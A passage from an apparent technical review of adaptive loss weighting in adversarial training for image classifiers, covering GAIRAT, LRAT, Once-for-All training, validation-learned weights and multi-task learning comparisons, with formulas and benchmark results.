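*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a more extreme rule, GAIRAT. It counts the PGD steps k needed to make the network misclassify an image, out of a maximum of K, and sets the weight to

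ω = ½ · [ 1 + tanh( s + 5 · (1 − 2k/K) ) ]

where s is an adjustable offset. With s = 0 and K = 10, the weight is almost 1 for an image that is already misclassified, 0.5 for one that survives five steps, and less than 0.0001 for one that survives all ten. GAIRAT then rescales the weights to average 1.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that a small change to the attack removed GAIRAT's lead. When they multiplied the network's output scores by ten while computing the perturbation, GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 53.8% to 43.9%. The same change weakened the attack on a network with ordinary adversarial training, whose lowest accuracy, 46.7%, came from the unscaled attack. Compared with that figure, GAIRAT went from seven points ahead to almost three behind. Running PGD for 200 steps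 without rescaling had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so more steps alone would not have exposed the problem.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, attribute the weakness to the choice of attack used to set the weights. GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2, but images that resist PGD may be vulnerable to another attack. Their alternative, LRAT, perturbs each image with both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack and weights the two copies separately. With their settings, the loss for one image is

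ω₁ · ℓ(x₁) + ω₂ · ℓ(x₂) + max(0, 0.1 − ω₁ − ω₂) · ℓ(x), with ω = 2 · √(1 − v)

For the PGD copy x₁, v is the probability of the correct label. For the Carlini–Wagner copy x₂, it is that probability minus the highest probability of a wrong label. A PGD copy with v = 0.75 gets a weight of 1, and one with v = 0.19 gets 1.8. The last term keeps some weight on an image even when both attacks fail badly. Gao and colleagues compared the methods using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

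| Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, equal weights | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| GAIRAT | 80.97 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| LRAT | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |

LRAT avoids GAIRAT's collapse, but under AutoAttack it scored only 0.03 points higher than equal weights, and it scored slightly lower than them on a WideResNet and on SVHN. Its gains are limited to the two attacks it trains on. Without the last term, LRAT scored 47.8% under AutoAttack, below training with equal weights, so the reweighting itself did not improve robustness to AutoAttack.

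### One network for many weights

Another approach is to train a single network that can use many weights. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, give the weight λ to the network as an extra input and minimise the average of

(1 − λ) · C(θ, λ) + λ · R(θ, λ)

over training images and randomly drawn values of λ. In most experiments they drew λ from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. Small added networks turn λ into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal features. After training, the user can change λ and get a different trade-off from the same parameters.

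Changing λ had little effect on the first version. On SVHN, robust accuracy stayed between 61.8% and 62.6% as λ ranged from 0.1 to 1, and clean accuracy never reached 94%. Wang, Chen and colleagues traced this to batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and spread. These statistics differed greatly between networks trained at λ = 0 and those trained at any larger value. They added a second set of normalisation layers, using one set for λ = 0 and the other for all larger values. Changing λ could then move a single SVHN network from 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy to 97.1% and 37.3%.

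Its trade-off curve was close to that of networks trained separately at each weight, and sometimes better. It also worked at values of λ between those used in training. The main robustness test was seven-step PGD, supplemented by 20-step PGD and two FGSM-type attacks. All of these attacks use gradients, so AutoAttack might change the comparison.

If the network had enough capacity to do its best at every λ, minimising the average would give the same trade-offs as training separately with fixed weights, and would miss the same networks on concave parts of the Pareto front. With limited capacity, results at some weights may be worse. But one training run can replace most of a grid search for someone who needs a minimum clean accuracy. They can test many values of λ on held-out images and keep the one that gives the most robustness while meeting that minimum.

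*Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) argues that conditioning a network on λ adds computation, storage and often delay at test time. But the extra computation can be small, and Wang, Chen and colleagues put it at about 1.7% for a ResNet-34 version whose width is also adjustable.

### Weights learned from a validation loss

A training procedure can also learn the weight by following the slope of a loss J on held-out images. An inner loop trains the network to minimise R + w · C, and an outer loop changes w to lower J. If the inner loop reaches a smooth minimum, the slope is

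dJ/dw = −∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇C

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R + w · C with respect to the parameters. H⁻¹ · ∇C describes how far the trained parameters would move if w rose slightly, and ∇J converts this movement into a change in held-out loss. For a deep network H is far too large to invert. A common kind of shortcut looks only one training step ahead, which replaces H⁻¹ with the learning rate. It raises w whenever a step that lowers the clean loss would also lower J.

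The earlier problem, with robust loss (1 − x)² and clean loss x², shows what this optimises. Suppose J is (1 − x)² + 2x². At w = 1, training gives x = 0.5 and the slope of J with respect to w is −0.25, so w rises. It stops at w = 2, the weight J already gives the clean loss. If J were the robust loss alone, w would fall to zero. On real data, w might stay above zero if the clean term reduced overfitting, but someone would still have to decide how much clean accuracy matters.

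This approach suits weights that matter only for the result they produce, such as α in MTL-IBP, where both terms estimate the same robust loss. Even for these weights, J has to be differentiable, and the obvious choices, a held-out IBP loss or PGD loss, have the same faults as in a grid search.

### Evidence from multi-task learning

Adaptive weights have been used for longer in multi-task learning, which trains one network for several tasks, and CA-AT's formula comes from this field. *Gradient Vaccine* (2020) uses the same expression to bring the gradients of different languages closer in translation models. Its target is a running average of the measured cosines, whereas CA-AT's γ is constant. For translation from English into four languages, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 22.5 with ordinary training, 23.0 with a constant target and 23.9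 with the running average. The ordinary model sampled languages in fixed proportions that were not tuned for this comparison, so better proportions might have closed some of the gap.

Two papers from 2022 tested such methods against simpler baselines. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues used a plain sum with every weight equal to 1 and tuned only ordinary regularisation, such as weight decay and early stopping. Their tests covered overlapping digits, 40 facial attributes, street scenes and simulated robot control. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum. One of them, PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes another, took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on the facial attributes.

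Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad effectively reweights the losses at every step, and note that the result extends to the formula in *Gradient Vaccine*. With two tasks, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposed, as CA-AT does. Kurin and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that these methods help mainly by reducing overfitting, which ordinary regularisation can also do. They do not rule out tasks where a plain sum of the losses does worse.

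Xin and colleagues tuned the fixed weights as well. Besides the translation results, they found that fixed weights formed the Pareto front on street scenes, where one task labels each pixel and the other estimates depth. Most of the best trade-offs gave the labelling task less than a fifth of the weight because its loss was about ten times larger than the depth loss. Kurin and colleagues had done well with equal weights on the same data set, so the two groups disagree about how much tuning matters, but neither found a consistent gain from adaptive methods.

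A poorly tuned baseline can easily produce an apparent gain. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over only three learning rates and found that the choice of those three changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. Repeating runs with several seeds would not reveal this. They also used the extra computation for a deeper network with fixed weights, which improved results on both translation tasks.

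Much of this also applies to CA-AT, which adjusts the weights on two losses with a formula from the same family and whose baseline has the same weaknesses. Robust training even has a similar precedent, since Rice and colleagues found that early-stopped PGD training matched TRADES. The objection about computing time is weaker here, because with only two losses the attack takes most of the time anyway.

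The evidence applies less to other adaptive weights. Neither 2022 paper tested a method that aims at a stated limit, as DALE does, so their results don't show whether a multiplier finds the right weight in fewer runs. Both papers also weighted whole tasks, while MART, GAIRAT and LRAT change the balance between images, which no single pair of fixed weights on clean and robust loss can reproduce. Finally, ordinary tasks have no adversary, whereas a robust training method can appear to improve by making its attack fail, as GAIRAT did. Tuning the fixed weights more thoroughly would not reveal that.
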